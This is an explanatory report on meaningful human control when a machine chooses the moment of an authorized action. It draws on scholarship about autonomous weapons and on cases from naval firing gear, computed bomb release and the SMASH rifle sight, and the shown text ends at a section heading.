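# Meaningful human control when automation decides the moment of action

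## What it means to authorize an action and leave its timing to a machine

Meaningful human control is a standard for machines that can do harm. Campaigners proposed it for weapons in 2013, and researchers have since applied it to medicine, driverless cars and artificial intelligence in general. It requires a person's part in what a machine does to be informed and effective, not merely formal. The standard becomes awkward to apply when a person decides on an action and a machine determines when it happens.

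Suppose someone loads a washing machine at nine in the evening, picks a program, presses start and goes to bed. The machine waits until the price of electricity drops below a limit and begins at ten past three. The person decided to run the wash but was asleep when it started. If a child had put a wool sweater in the drum at half past nine, the machine would still have started.

In this report, timing delegation means that a person authorizes a particular action and a machine chooses when to execute it. Gun sights, missiles, stock orders and AI agents that shop for their users can all work this way. The release condition is whatever must be true before the machine acts, such as a low enough price for a stock order. The window runs from the authorization to the last moment the machine may act, and to abort an action is to cancel it during the window.

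### What, when and whether

In 2008 the neuroscientists Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard proposed a model of intentional action that fits the washing machine rather well. It divides an action into what a person does, when they do it, and whether they do it at all. Brass and Haggard held that these components are partly independent, both in thought and in the brain, whereas an earlier view attributed all three to a single system for willed action.

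Zapparoli, Seghezzi and Paulesu (2017), in *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action*, checked the model against 15 brain-imaging studies. Along the inner wall of the frontal lobe, activity linked to decisions about whether to act clustered further forward than activity linked to decisions about content and timing. The evidence is thin, since only five of the 15 studies dealt with timing. When the same researchers used a much larger database, they found that the separation there came from experiments in which people responded to signals, not from those in which people acted on their own intentions.

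*Dissociating what and when of intentional actions* (Krieghoff, Brass and colleagues, 2009) varied two of the components separately. Volunteers in a scanner saw a pair of letters, then heard four tones a second apart, and had to press a key in time with the third or fourth. One letter either specified the left or right key or let the volunteer choose. The other did the same for the tone. Choosing the key and choosing the moment engaged different brain areas, but a follow-up analysis also showed an interaction, and the researchers concluded that the two decisions are interdependent. Their example is a footballer near the goal, who has to decide whether to pass or shoot, and when. The choice depends on the timing because a pass that would work now may fail a second later.

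The model gives us terms for asking whether a person who leaves a machine to decide when to act also gives up the decision whether to act. The anatomy itself implies nothing about machines.

Leaving the timing of an action to a machine sometimes clearly also leaves open whether the action happens. A washing machine set to start at the cheapest moment before seven will run, and the machine picks only the time. If it is set to start once the electricity price falls below ten cents, and the price stays at twelve all night, it won't run, so the price determines whether the wash happens. But the person chose the limit, so it is fairer to say that they made a conditional decision, which the machine carries out by checking the condition. That description works as long as the condition captures what the person cares about.

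People can also lose control over "whether" less visibly, by giving up the chance to reconsider. Those who choose their own moment keep that chance until they act. A driver waiting to pull out into traffic can still decide not to go, and Brass and Haggard counted this kind of holding back as part of the "whether" component. (In one of their experiments, which Zapparoli and colleagues describe, a region at the front of the brain's midline was more active when participants deliberately withheld a movement than when they completed it.) Someone who delegates the moment loses the chance to reconsider unless they keep watching and can still abort. The machine doesn't gain the ability to make that judgement, so after the person authorizes the action, nobody is deciding whether it should still go ahead.

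### Three accounts of control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group that wanted limits on autonomous weapons. Three years after the phrase was first used, Roff and Moyes (2016) set out the reasoning behind it in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, written for diplomats at the United Nations weapons talks in Geneva. Their first premise is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. Their second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer gives the cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

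Roff and Moyes say that being present at the moment of action and pressing the button is not enough for control. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, describes such a person as a poorly trained operator who pushes a button each time a red light goes on, a "human rubber stamp" and probably a scapegoat later. When timing is delegated, the person decides first and the computer picks the moment afterwards. The button premise does not settle whether a person must be present at that moment to have control. Someone who thought hard about the decision hours earlier may well have had more control than someone who pressed the button on cue.

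Roff and Moyes list what strengthens control: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user; timely human action with a capacity for timely intervention; and accountability. Delegating the timing separates the human action from the intervention. A person must start the process while the information behind the decision is still relevant. The washing machine's owner did so, but the information later went stale, and control then depended on the capacity for intervention. Roff and Moyes allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention can come from a person, a process or another system. No human can intervene within picoseconds, so on this account an automatic safeguard can sometimes replace a person's power to abort.

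Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) give a more philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They build on guidance control, a concept from the free will debate, in which people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. They derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition is that the system should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who has a proper moral understanding of what the system does.

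Timing delegation tends to do well on tracing, because there is one authorization and usually one person who gave it. But that person has to have understood more than the situation at the moment of authorization, since the machine may act at any point in the window that follows. Tracking is harder still, because once the person has stopped watching, reasons can affect the action only through the release condition and any other checks built into the machine. The washing machine can respond to the price of electricity, which was one of its owner's reasons, but not to the sweater.

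Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, thinks the tracking condition is too strict. His counterexample is an office thermostat. It cannot register that a colleague coming to a meeting has a medical condition and needs a warm room, yet the owner who set it clearly controls the temperature. Wood then supposes that the owner can change the setting only early in the morning, and so delegates without being able to abort later. He says an owner who forgets the colleague has failed in a duty but still had control.

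That is persuasive if the visit was already in the diary. But suppose the colleague arranges it at noon, when the owner can no longer change the setting, and then falls ill. The owner did nothing careless, and the thermostat worked as intended. We can still say that the owner controlled the thermostat, but it is much less clear that the owner controlled whether the room would be warm at two o'clock, which is what the colleague cared about.

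In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini identify three functions of human control. As a fail-safe actor, the person keeps a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians or causing excessive damage. As an "accountability attractor", the person is someone a court can hold responsible if the weapon's use breaks the law. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a decision affecting someone's life, body or property comes from a moral agent and not from an artifact.

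Delegating the timing affects some of these functions more than others. If a commander has chosen this particular target, a moral agent has made the decision about it, and a delay of a few seconds hardly changes that. Accountability also remains, though it weakens as the window grows, because the commander can argue that nobody could have foreseen what happened in between. The fail-safe function is affected most, because it requires somebody who can notice that something has gone wrong and stop the action, which nobody can do in a window without an abort.

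Amoroso and Tamburrini reach a similar view of planned attacks. Where people have already picked the targets at the planning stage, they write, operators need only confirm that nothing has changed that could make the operation unlawful. This rule puts a human check at the end of the interval, which full delegation of timing would remove. They also reject weapons that act with no further human involvement after activation, unless limits on space and time are so tight that the targeting decisions still trace reliably to a person.

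### Detail of execution, or part of the decision

Behind these theories are two opposed views of timing. One treats timing as a detail of execution. Once a person has settled what the machine may act on and under what limits, the exact instant matters no more than the exact path of a bullet. Wood gives the fullest defense of this view, though he is defending weapons that also select their own targets with no human able to intervene. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He argues that control belongs to the policy loop. Otherwise, anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and missiles that guide themselves after launch would all be inherently suspect, and he takes it as obvious that they are not.

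Wood's method is to narrow the possible outcomes beforehand. If an anti-tank weapon cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer, the commander keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or uses it at night, when farmers are asleep but enemy tanks are still deployed. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the Dutch government has similarly argued that commanders exercise enough control when they plan the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this may suit targets known in advance, but object that the conditions that justified activating a weapon can change quickly once it is on its way, especially if it circles for hours searching for a target.

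On another view, timing is part of the decision to attack because the facts that justified the decision can change. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) makes this case from the laws of war. It was written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A house is a lawful target while enemy troops use it but may stop being one when they leave, and civilians may walk into a street that was empty. Whether an attack is lawful depends on the circumstances at the time, and those carrying it out must cancel or suspend it if the target turns out to be unlawful or the expected civilian harm disproportionate.

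Boulanin and colleagues also hold that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, since from then on anyone within its area who matches its target description is in danger. On this view, the whole period in which the weapon may strike is part of the attack, so the duty to cancel lasts throughout. But that duty applies only once a problem "becomes apparent", and it is hard to see how this could happen if no one is monitoring the attack.

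The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. Wood concedes that precautions must increase with the distance and time between release and impact. Boulanin and colleagues accept limits set in advance as a form of control, including limits on how long a weapon may operate, and they list human supervision as a measure to use where necessary. The two sides disagree about whether advance limits can ever be enough without someone able to step in.

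The lists of conditions that Crootof collects differ in the same way. A committee of roboticists and other scholars who campaign against robot weapons demanded in 2014 that a commander be able to perceive changes since an attack was planned, and that there be a means to abort it rapidly. A Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security, asked for informed and conscious decisions, sufficient information, and proper testing and training, but did not mention a means to abort. A weapon that its operator cannot recall after launch could therefore meet the think tank's conditions but not the committee's. Crootof also notes that people may have different degrees of control over different aspects of an attack, including why, how, against whom, where and when it happens. So there may be no single answer to whether a given machine is under human control.

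### Six questions for comparing cases

Six questions make it possible to compare cases that seem as different as a rifle sight and a stock order.

1. Who fixed the object of the action? Amoroso and Tamburrini place a missile that locks on to a target its operator has chosen at their highest level of human control. A missile that searches a "kill box", an area the operator has marked out, is different: they see a missing link between the human decision and the thing the missile hits.

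2. What is the release condition? It may be a clock time, which is bound to arrive, or a price or a computed hit, which may not. It also matters how much of the person's reasoning the condition contains.

3. How long does the window last?

4. Can the person abort in time? A cancel button is of little use to someone who cannot see what is happening or has less time than it takes to react. Even with enough time, people tend to trust a machine's choice too much, and Amoroso and Tamburrini report that this gets worse when overriding the machine is the only task left to the human.

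5. What can change meanwhile? The answer depends on the setting far more than on the machine. Some facts are also harmless when they change, and only those that would have altered the decision count.

6. Does the authorization lapse? Wood mentions a weapon that switches itself off an hour after launch. Without some such limit, a permission that someone gave for one situation stays in force in every later one.

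### How the risk grows with the window

The third and fifth questions are related, and a short calculation with invented numbers illustrates how.

Suppose that a fact which matters to the decision changes at a constant average rate *r*, and that one change is as likely at any moment as at any other. Cut a window of length *T* into *n* short slices. The chance of a change in one slice is about *rT/n*, so the chance of getting through all of them with no change is (1 − *rT/n*)ⁿ. As the slices get finer this approaches exp(−*rT*). The chance of at least one change during the window is therefore

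1 − exp(−*rT*).

| Window | One change per ten minutes on average | One change per day on average |
|---|---|---|
| Half a second | 0.08% | 0.0006% |
| 30 seconds | 4.9% | 0.03% |
| One hour | 99.8% | 4.1% |

If a situation changes every ten minutes on average, the risk that it will change between authorization and action is negligible for a delay of half a second. The risk is about one in twenty after thirty seconds and one in two after seven minutes. A person who authorizes an action an hour ahead is almost certainly deciding about a situation that will no longer exist. The risk depends only on the rate of change multiplied by the delay, so an hour's delay in a quiet setting can carry slightly less risk than thirty seconds in a busy one. No fixed number of seconds could therefore separate acceptable delegation from unacceptable delegation.

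The formula leaves out the abort and any sensors that recheck the situation before the machine acts. Both help, though perhaps less than one would hope. If rechecking catches nine changes in ten, there is still a 45% chance that it misses a change during the hour-long window in the busy setting. Real rates also vary over time. A street outside a school is calm for most of the afternoon and then fills within minutes, so the average rate over the day is a poor guide to the risk at the moment the machine acts.

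The rate can also depend on the release condition itself. Someone may leave an order to buy a share if its price falls, and the price may then fall because of bad news about the company. The machine would then buy just when the person would most have wanted to reconsider. A calculation that assumes changes arrive at random doesn't account for this.

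## Naval guns and bombers that release at a computed instant

More than a century ago, navies began leaving the moment of firing to machines, within windows of only a few seconds. They did this because a ship's gun tilts as the ship rolls. Even when the crew has set the right elevation for the range, the shot will fall short or fly over the target unless the deck is at the angle the crew allowed for.

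The crew of a light gun could keep moving the barrel to cancel the ship's roll. A battleship's main guns were too heavy to elevate that fast, as the history site Naval Gazing explains, so they had to fire at one point of the roll. In 1907 the Royal Navy installed a central sight, called a director, on HMS *Africa*. The man who aimed with it, the director layer, set his crosshairs so that the target would pass through them at a chosen point in the roll, and pressed the firing key when it did.

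### Why a twentieth of a second mattered

Suppose a ship rolls 5 degrees to each side and takes 12 seconds to complete a roll. Its deck is at 5 sin(2π*t*/12) degrees *t* seconds after passing level. The deck moves fastest as it passes level, at 2π × 5/12, or about 2.6 degrees per second. A practiced gunlayer can learn to press the trigger early to allow for his reaction time, but his timing will still vary a little. If it varies by 0.05 seconds as the deck passes level, the gun's angle when it fires varies by about 0.13 degrees.

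That error would make a shell fired at 750 meters per second and a low elevation land about 260 meters too near or too far, if we ignore air resistance. A battleship lying broadside to the gun is only about 30 meters wide along the line of fire.

Timing matters less at the end of a roll, because the ship hardly moves there. The same slip of 0.05 seconds would shift the aim by less than two thousandths of a degree. But rolls vary in size. If the layer expects the ship to reach 5 degrees and it turns back at 4.5, his shot is off by half a degree. Firing when the ship is level is more dependable, since it passes through level on every roll, but the layer then has to get the timing right.

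### Gyroscopes in the firing circuit

In 1895 Ludwig Obry, of the Austro-Hungarian port of Pola, patented a machine to time the firing of ships' guns. His US patent, *Gyroscopic controlled firing mechanism for ships guns*, followed in 1897. Earlier devices had used a pendulum to sense when the deck was level, but a pendulum on a rolling ship starts to swing. Obry used a gyroscope, a fast-spinning wheel that keeps its orientation while the ship moves around it. The gyroscope worked an electrical contact, and the firing current had to pass through both this contact and the gunner's switch, so once the gunner closed his switch, the gun fired when the deck next came level. The crew could adjust a screw to make the contact close slightly early, to allow for the time gunpowder takes to burn.

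A ship with a 12-second roll passes level every six seconds, so the gunner at a broadside gun would have waited six seconds at most. By the formula in the previous section, if the situation changes once every ten minutes on average, the chance of a change during a six-second wait is about 1%. Turret guns were harder because they can point in any direction. Obry offered a circuit for them that closed only when the ship was level both lengthwise and crosswise, so the wait could be much longer.

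The Royal Navy adopted the idea widely. *Progress in Gunnery Material, 1921*, an Admiralty handbook, refers to the Henderson Firing Gear as fitted in all ships. James Henderson, a professor at the naval college in Greenwich, invented the gear. According to the Grace's Guide entry *James B. Henderson*, he received £12,500 after the First World War from the royal commission that rewarded inventors.

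The handbook explains how the gear changed the layer's job. Without it, he fired when his crosshairs were on the target. With it, he pressed the trigger when the vertical wire was on the target, which meant the guns pointed in the right direction, and the gear completed the firing circuit when the ship's roll brought them to the right elevation. Pressing the trigger thus became an order to fire at the next suitable moment rather than immediately.

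According to the handbook, this arrangement is preferable when the target is out of sight. The layer then has to keep the guns pointed without seeing the target, and the gear lets him "devote his whole attention" to that and to the trigger. In December 1943 the Admiralty (1943) was still issuing maintenance instructions that covered Henderson gyros.

Guns could also be corrected for a ship's roll without leaving the moment of firing to a machine. *Mechanical Solution*, a chapter in a US Navy gunnery textbook, describes a gyroscopic instrument called the stable vertical. It continuously measured the tilt of the deck, both along the line of sight and across it, and sent the figures to a mechanical computer that corrected the aim of the guns. Sailors had previously measured the tilt by keeping telescopes on the horizon, a method the textbook describes as "subject to human error" and useless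 when nobody could see the horizon. With continuous correction, a gun that can move fast enough stays on target throughout the roll, and the crew can fire at any time. The Henderson gear therefore took over the choice of moment partly because the guns moved too slowly; with faster guns, the layer could have kept that choice without losing accuracy.

Tank guns have a similar problem, because a tank crossing rough ground pitches faster than its heavy gun can follow. In many modern tanks, stabilizers keep the gunner's sight steady on the target while motors drive the barrel after it, and the barrel lags or overshoots slightly. When the gunner pulls the trigger, the fire-control system holds the shot until the barrel lines up with the sight, after allowing for the range and the target's movement. This method, called coincidence firing, usually delays the shot by a fraction of a second. Computerized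 rifle sights now do something similar to compensate for a soldier's unsteady hands.

### Bombs released by a computer

A bomb keeps the aircraft's forward speed as it falls, so the crew has to release it well before reaching the target. Dropped from 6,000 meters at a speed of 110 meters per second, again ignoring air resistance, it falls for about 35 seconds and travels almost four kilometers forward. Releasing it half a second late moves the impact by 55 meters. The crew also had to allow for wind and air resistance. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force writes in *Bombing as a Technical Problem* that doing these calculations by hand in combat would have been almost impossible.

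The Norden bombsight, which American bombers carried in the Second World War, calculated the moment of release mechanically. The bombardier entered the airspeed, wind direction and altitude, according to Air University's *Once top secret WWII bombsights see light of day*. The sight displayed two marks on a scale, one for the point where it was aimed at that moment and one for the aim point. According to the San Diego Air & Space Museum's *Norden Bombsight*, the first mark slid toward the second as the bomber approached, and the sight released the bombs automatically when they met. In Army bombers the sight was linked to an autopilot, so the bombardier steered the aircraft by adjusting the sight. He chose the target and kept the crosshairs on it through the final approach, but he did not press anything at the moment of release.

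Some fighters of the 1950s had a switch for choosing between manual and automatic bomb release. In manual, a circle of light in the gunsight went out at the correct release point, and the pilot then pressed a button to drop the bomb. In automatic, the pilot held the button down beforehand, and the sight released the bomb at the release point.

Comparing the manual and automatic settings is a good way to test how much a button press adds to the pilot's control. In both, the pilot picks the target and flies the approach, and the sight calculates the moment of release. In manual, the pilot also presses the button, which adds a reaction time and perhaps a last chance to hold back. A pilot who understands what is going on has much the same control in either setting. Roff and Moyes's objection to pressing on cue applies to a pilot who lacks that understanding.

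Later aircraft turned the automatic setting into a standard mode, which pilots call the continuously computed release point. The pilot marks a target, follows steering cues and holds down a button to consent, and the computer drops the bomb. *Specifying Software Requirements for Complex Systems* (Heninger, 1980) describes the flight program of the US Navy's A-7 attack aircraft, which had about 12,000 instructions, gave the pilot steering cues and calculated when to release weapons. The full specification, *Software Requirements for the A-7E Aircraft* (Alspaugh, Faulk and colleagues, 1992), lists the "release enable button" on the pilot's stick as an input and the bomb release as a separate output that the program switches on and off. As its name suggests, the button permits a release, which the program then carries out.

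The main alternative lets the pilot choose the moment of release. The computer continuously calculates where a bomb would land if released now, and displays that point as a marker over the pilot's view of the ground. *Continuously Computed Impact Point (CCIP)*, a US Navy training text, tells the pilot to press the release button when the marker is over the target. Accuracy again depends on human timing, since an aircraft at 230 meters per second covers 23 meters in a tenth of a second, but the pilot decides while looking at the target. In the automatic mode, a pilot may mark the target well before release, or may attack a place hidden by cloud or darkness.

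Some crews gave up the steering as well. Keene (1974), in *Radar Bomb Scoring with Computer Controlled Bombing Systems*, contrasts attacks that the pilot controls with attacks in which a computer on the ground, working with a radar and the aircraft's autopilot, guides the aircraft to a calculated point where the bomb drops automatically. Keene prefers the ground computer for estimating where a practice bomb would have landed, because a pilot's small late changes in speed and dive angle are hard to measure by radar. However, a pilot who had second thoughts would also act on them by making late changes.

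### What the crew could stop

Crews could generally cancel until the moment of release. In Obry's circuit, a gunner who opened his switch before the deck came level would have prevented the shot. Heatblur's flight simulator manual for the F-14 fighter describes a similar rule, in which the computer releases the bombs only if the pilot is still holding the button at the release point. Bombers also had a master armament switch for the whole system. According to the US Navy textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery, Volume 2*, no bombs could drop while this switch was open, and some aircraft had further switches that blocked a release while the bomb bay doors were closed or the wheels were down.

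Requiring the pilot to hold down a button until the bomb is released is a better safeguard than providing a cancel button, because a pilot who faints, is hit or has doubts lets go, and the bomb stays on the aircraft. The washing machine in the previous section, by contrast, would run unless its owner stopped it. Still, holding the button shows only that the pilot has not withdrawn consent, not that the pilot is still thinking about whether to attack.

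In a tank, the wait is too short for the gunner to change his mind, but little else can change in that time either. The longest interval that nobody could interrupt came after a bomb's release. An unguided bomb dropped from 6,000 meters falls for about 35 seconds, several times the longest wait for a ship to come level. A bombardier who saw a hospital's red cross one second after the bombs left could not stop them, whether he or the sight had chosen the instant. Flying lower would have done more to reduce the risk of people walking into the target area than having the bombardier release the bombs by hand.

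Those who built and used this equipment described it as help for the crew. The Admiralty's handbook lists steadier aim and freed attention as benefits, and gives simplicity as the reason for leaving the Henderson gear out of a planned turret sight. A caption from November 1944, which the National WWII Museum reproduces in *Bombardier of a Navy plane uses Norden bombsight*, calls the sight a "Mechanical Brain", but also describes the bombardier as using it to determine when to release his bombs, as if the decision were still his. This evidence is modest, because a gunnery handbook and a wartime publicity photograph are unlikely places to find moral doubts, and people who feared losing control to a machine may have written elsewhere.

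### What existing practice proves

If crews have fired this way for a century, a standard that rules it out may require something that military practice never had. Ekelhof uses a modern mission to develop this doubt in *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 post on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog that does not represent the organization's views. Diplomats often talk of "maintaining" human control over weapons, which assumes that people have it now. Ekelhof draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners to ask whether the pilot of an ordinary crewed aircraft has that control.

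In the example, an F-16 attacks a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a night of heavy rain and thick cloud. Staff at headquarters have already approved the target, estimated the risk to civilians as low and recommended the weapons. The pilot receives the coordinates and flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound. The computer suggests the best time to release, the pilot presses the switch, and the bombs steer themselves to the coordinates. The pilot probably never sees the target, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyze whether the attack is legal.

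Ekelhof thinks one can argue either way about whether this pilot has meaningful control. Pressing a switch at a computer's suggestion hardly looks like an informed decision, but the pilot knows what the target is and what the bomb should do to it. Ekelhof suspects that this is the wrong question, however, because control is distributed among the people who choose targets, estimate harm, set restrictions and fly the mission. A rule that covered only the person who releases the weapon would leave out most of the decisions that matter. If the rule rested on a misunderstanding of how attacks work, it could weaken existing law.

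This is a good reason not to require whoever fires to make every decision personally. Wood's defense of the "policy loop" also relies on accepted practice. Neither argument can prove that the existing arrangements are good enough, because armies have long done things that later rules forbade. The bombardier over Hiroshima used a Norden sight, for example, and a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions prohibits bombing that treats a whole city as a single military target. Someone who accepts Ekelhof's description of the F-16 mission could conclude either that the standard is too strict or that pilots should know more before they release a bomb.

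The F-16 example also has a problem that distributing control does not solve. Suppose a family takes shelter in the compound an hour after headquarters approves the attack. The planners have finished their work, the pilot cannot see through the cloud, and the bombs follow coordinates. Several people have made careful decisions, but unless someone is still watching the compound, nobody can notice the family and call off the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini assign this fail-safe function to human control. The mission needs it most during the hour or more between the approval and the bombing, and the computer's choice of release time has almost no bearing on it.

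A long record of use is some evidence in an arrangement's favor, because it gives crews and commanders time to find out where the arrangement fails, but that record covers only particular conditions. In the cases from the Henderson gear to the F-14, a person had selected the target, the machine waited seconds or less after that person pressed the trigger or reached the release point, and the person was still at the controls. US policy on autonomous weapons likewise allows a weapon to time a shot at a target that a person has selected. The record of the battleship's gun offers little support for a weapon that waits for hours after its operator has gone, even though both fire at an instant that a machine computes.

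## The SMASH rifle sight, which holds the shot until it should hit

SMASH is a computerized sight for ordinary assault rifles. Once the shooter has chosen a target, the sight keeps the rifle from firing until the bullet should hit. Naval and tank guns have long worked in a similar way, but with SMASH the unsteady platform is a soldier's body, and the target may be a person in a street. The Israeli company Smart Shooter makes the sight, and its data sheet, *SMASH 3000* (2026), lists a weight of 740 grams and a daytime range of 300 meters against ground targets and 100 meters against small drones.

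### From lock to shot

The shooter first holds down a button near the front of the rifle, and the sight draws a rectangle around each possible target in view. According to the Israeli army (IDF, 2023), the shooter then picks one and releases the button, which locks the sight onto it. The computer tracks the target and predicts where it will be when a bullet arrives. The shooter squeezes the trigger and keeps it squeezed while moving the rifle toward the aiming mark. The rifle fires when the predicted point of impact meets the target's predicted position.

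The company's core patent, *Firearm, aiming system therefor, method of operating the firearm* (Ehrlich, 2018), describes a tolerance area around the aiming point, so the aim does not have to be perfect. The computer permits the shot once the aim enters this area, and it adjusts the area for the target's size, distance and speed and for how much the barrel is shaking.

A later patent, *Firearm trigger control device* (2025), explains how the rifle delays the shot. A pin behind the trigger stops it just short of the point where it would release the hammer, and a small motor-driven cam keeps the pin in place while the shooter goes on pressing. When the firing signal comes, the cam turns, the pin gives way, and the pressure of the finger completes the pull, so the computer determines when the shooter's force takes effect. Letting go of the trigger while the pin is blocking it therefore cancels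 the shot, because nothing else pushes the trigger the rest of the way. Permission to fire lasts only as long as the shooter keeps pressing, as it did for the pilot who had to hold down a release button.

The shooter can also bypass the sight. A slight shake of the weapon switches it off, which the IDF presents as an answer to fears that the rifle might stay blocked. *This 'Guaranteed Hit' Tech Could Be Added to Army's Next-Gen Squad Weapon* (Cox, 2020) reports that a company demonstrator at a 2020 trade show said a shooter can fire without the lock at any time, for instance at someone very close. A US Air Force photo caption in *Beale Security Forces uses one shot AI enhancing capabilities* (Montes, 2019) credits the device with limiting friendly fire because the weapon cannot fire unless someone has purposely locked it on. The overrides make that claim look too strong.

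Civilians could buy something similar from 2013, when the American company TrackingPoint released its "precision guided" hunting rifles. MINDEF (2014), an article from Singapore's defense ministry, traces the idea to a 2009 safari in Tanzania, where the company's chairman was trying to shoot a gazelle at long range. To use the rifle, a hunter tagged a point on the animal through the scope, then pulled and held the trigger. According to Sporting Shooter, the rifle fired when the crosshairs realigned with the tag. Ehrlich's patent cites an older European design for an infantry weapon that would fire when the target's coordinates matched a preset reference.

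### How long the rifle waits

A simple model gives a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose the barrel swings only from side to side, by 3 milliradians each way, once per second. A real rifle also moves up and down, and its motion is never this regular. A milliradian is the angle that one meter spans at one kilometer, so a person half a meter wide at 200 meters, or a drone 25 centimeters wide at 100 meters, extends 1.25 milliradians to each side of center.

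After *t* seconds the barrel points 3 sin(2π*t*) milliradians off center. It is on target whenever the sine lies between −0.417 and 0.417, because 1.25/3 is 0.417. The angle whose sine is 0.417 is 0.43 radians, and each full swing of 2π radians contains four stretches of that length, so the barrel is on target for

4 × 0.43 / 2π ≈ 27% of the time.

The barrel crosses the target twice a second, staying on it for about 0.14 seconds each time, with gaps of about 0.36 seconds between crossings. Someone who squeezed the trigger at a random moment would wait 0.13 seconds on average for the shot, and 0.36 at most. Adding vertical movement would make the waits longer. If the target were as small vertically as it is horizontally, and the two movements were independent, the barrel would be on target only 7 or 8% of the time.

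A bystander walking at 1.5 meters per second covers about 54 centimeters in the longest gap, roughly the width of the person the rifle is pointed at. Someone who was clear of the line of fire when the shooter squeezed the trigger could therefore be in it when the rifle fires. The gap hardly matters in a calm setting. But in a struggle where people cross the line of fire every two seconds on average, the chance that someone crosses it during the gap is about one in six, according to the formula in the first section.

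With an ordinary rifle, people can also step into the line of fire too late for anyone to stop the shot. A shooter needs about a fifth of a second to react to what they see, and a rifle bullet takes about a quarter of a second to travel 200 meters. At that range, the shooter can't respond to anything that happens in the last 0.45 seconds or so before impact, with or without the sight. A shooter who holds the trigger, keeps watching and is ready to let go can respond to anything earlier. In principle, then, the wait does not reduce the shooter's ability to stop the shot.

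With an ordinary rifle, the shooter's last act is deciding when to fire. With SMASH, the shooter has already decided to fire and is busy following an aiming mark, without knowing exactly when the shot will come. The sight is as safe as an ordinary rifle only if shooters keep judging the scene after they have squeezed the trigger, and neither the patents nor the sales literature contains any evidence on whether they do.

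### Hit rates and stray bullets

Smart Shooter publishes a chart of "sample test results" for first shots at moving targets 100 meters away, with the shooter standing and the rifle unsupported. Trainees and experienced shooters both hit 80% of the time with SMASH, against 20% or less with an ordinary red-dot sight. The chart does not give the number of shots. Elsewhere the company claims 95%, a figure repeated in *SMASH2000* (Gramegna, 2026), and the IDF credits the sight with quadrupling a soldier's chance of hitting a moving target. A fourfold gain is at least plausible. In the swaying-barrel model, a shooter firing at random moments would hit 27% of the time, and a perfect sight would raise that almost fourfold, though a steadier shooter would gain less.

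Independent numbers are harder to find. Shephard Media's *US Army puts SMASH 2000 to the test* reports that soldiers fired thousands of rounds with SMASH and with standard sights in an official US Army comparison at Aberdeen Proving Ground. The hit rates do not seem to be public. The Army later bought the sight, which suggests that the results were good.

A Dutch army trial produced a more specific figure, though it too reached the public through the manufacturer. Shephard Media's *Dutch troops conduct more SMASH C-UAS trials* reports that soldiers hit all 67 of their drone targets, taking up to three locked shots at each. A fair number of those shots could still have missed. If each shot has an 80% chance of hitting, three shots will hit at least once 99.2% of the time, and a run of 67 successes has a better than even chance. The demonstrator used the phrase "guaranteed hit" to Cox, but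 the company's own chart shows one first shot in five missing. The computer can predict where a target will be only if the target keeps moving as before while the bullet is in the air.

Even so, protecting bystanders is a serious argument for better accuracy. On the company's figures, the sight would raise the hit rate from 20% to 80%, which would cut stray bullets from four per hit to one for every four hits, a 16-fold reduction. In a crowded street or on a busy air base, that could easily matter more than a delay of a tenth of a second. Smart Shooter makes the same argument when it advertises less collateral damage.

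The benefit would shrink if soldiers began taking shots they would once have thought too difficult. It also doesn't extend to people the shooter has mistaken for enemies, who are more likely to be killed because the sight rarely misses.

### Who has bought it, for drones and for people

Most sales outside Israel have been for shooting down drones. In June 2020, a US military office responsible for small drones chose SMASH as its only weapon for soldiers on foot that destroys drones by hitting them, the company told Janes (2022). The US Army later placed orders, including one in October 2023 (Wasserbly, 2023) and one for $13 million in May 2025. By September 2026, the American services had thousands of the sights, and a Pentagon task force had signed a three-year agreement to buy up to $150 million worth, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Smart Shooter secures $150m. contract for SMASH 2000LE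 counter-drone systems*. The actual amount depends on later orders.

The British Army ordered 225 sights for £4.6 million, also for use against drones (British Army, *Game-changing anti-drone weapon sight for Army’s close combat soldiers*). Germany uses the system too. At the end of November 2026, Smart Shooter made a $1.1 million sale to another European NATO member (The Jerusalem Post, *Israeli company Smart Shooter wins $1.1 million NATO counter-drone contract*).

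Israel has used the sight more widely. Its defense ministry ordered 2,250 in 2018 for infantry and elite units, according to Who Profits, a research center that campaigns against companies involved in the Israeli occupation. In its own account of that year, the army mentions incendiary kites and balloons from Gaza. Who Profits says the sight was introduced during the mass demonstrations at the Gaza fence. In December 2023 the IDF wrote that soldiers fighting in Gaza were using thousands of the sights, and that they helped against both drones and "terrorists". One battalion shot down seven drones within seconds. Neither account says how many shots soldiers fired at people with the sight, or how many bystanders they hit.

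Who Profits also describes weapon stations, made by the same company and mounted above checkpoints and refugee camps in the West Bank, that can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. These stations are a separate product from the SMASH sight, and their operators control them remotely.

Whether the target is a drone or a person matters for judging control. A drone cannot surrender, and a soldier who sees one approaching a base has little reason to call off the shot in the next half second. If the drone turns out to be friendly, usually only equipment is lost. But a soldier who has authorized a shot at a person may have reason to stop at any moment. Soldiers can switch the same sight between aerial and ground modes in the field, so a sight bought for one purpose can also be used for the other.

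### What the computer checks before it fires

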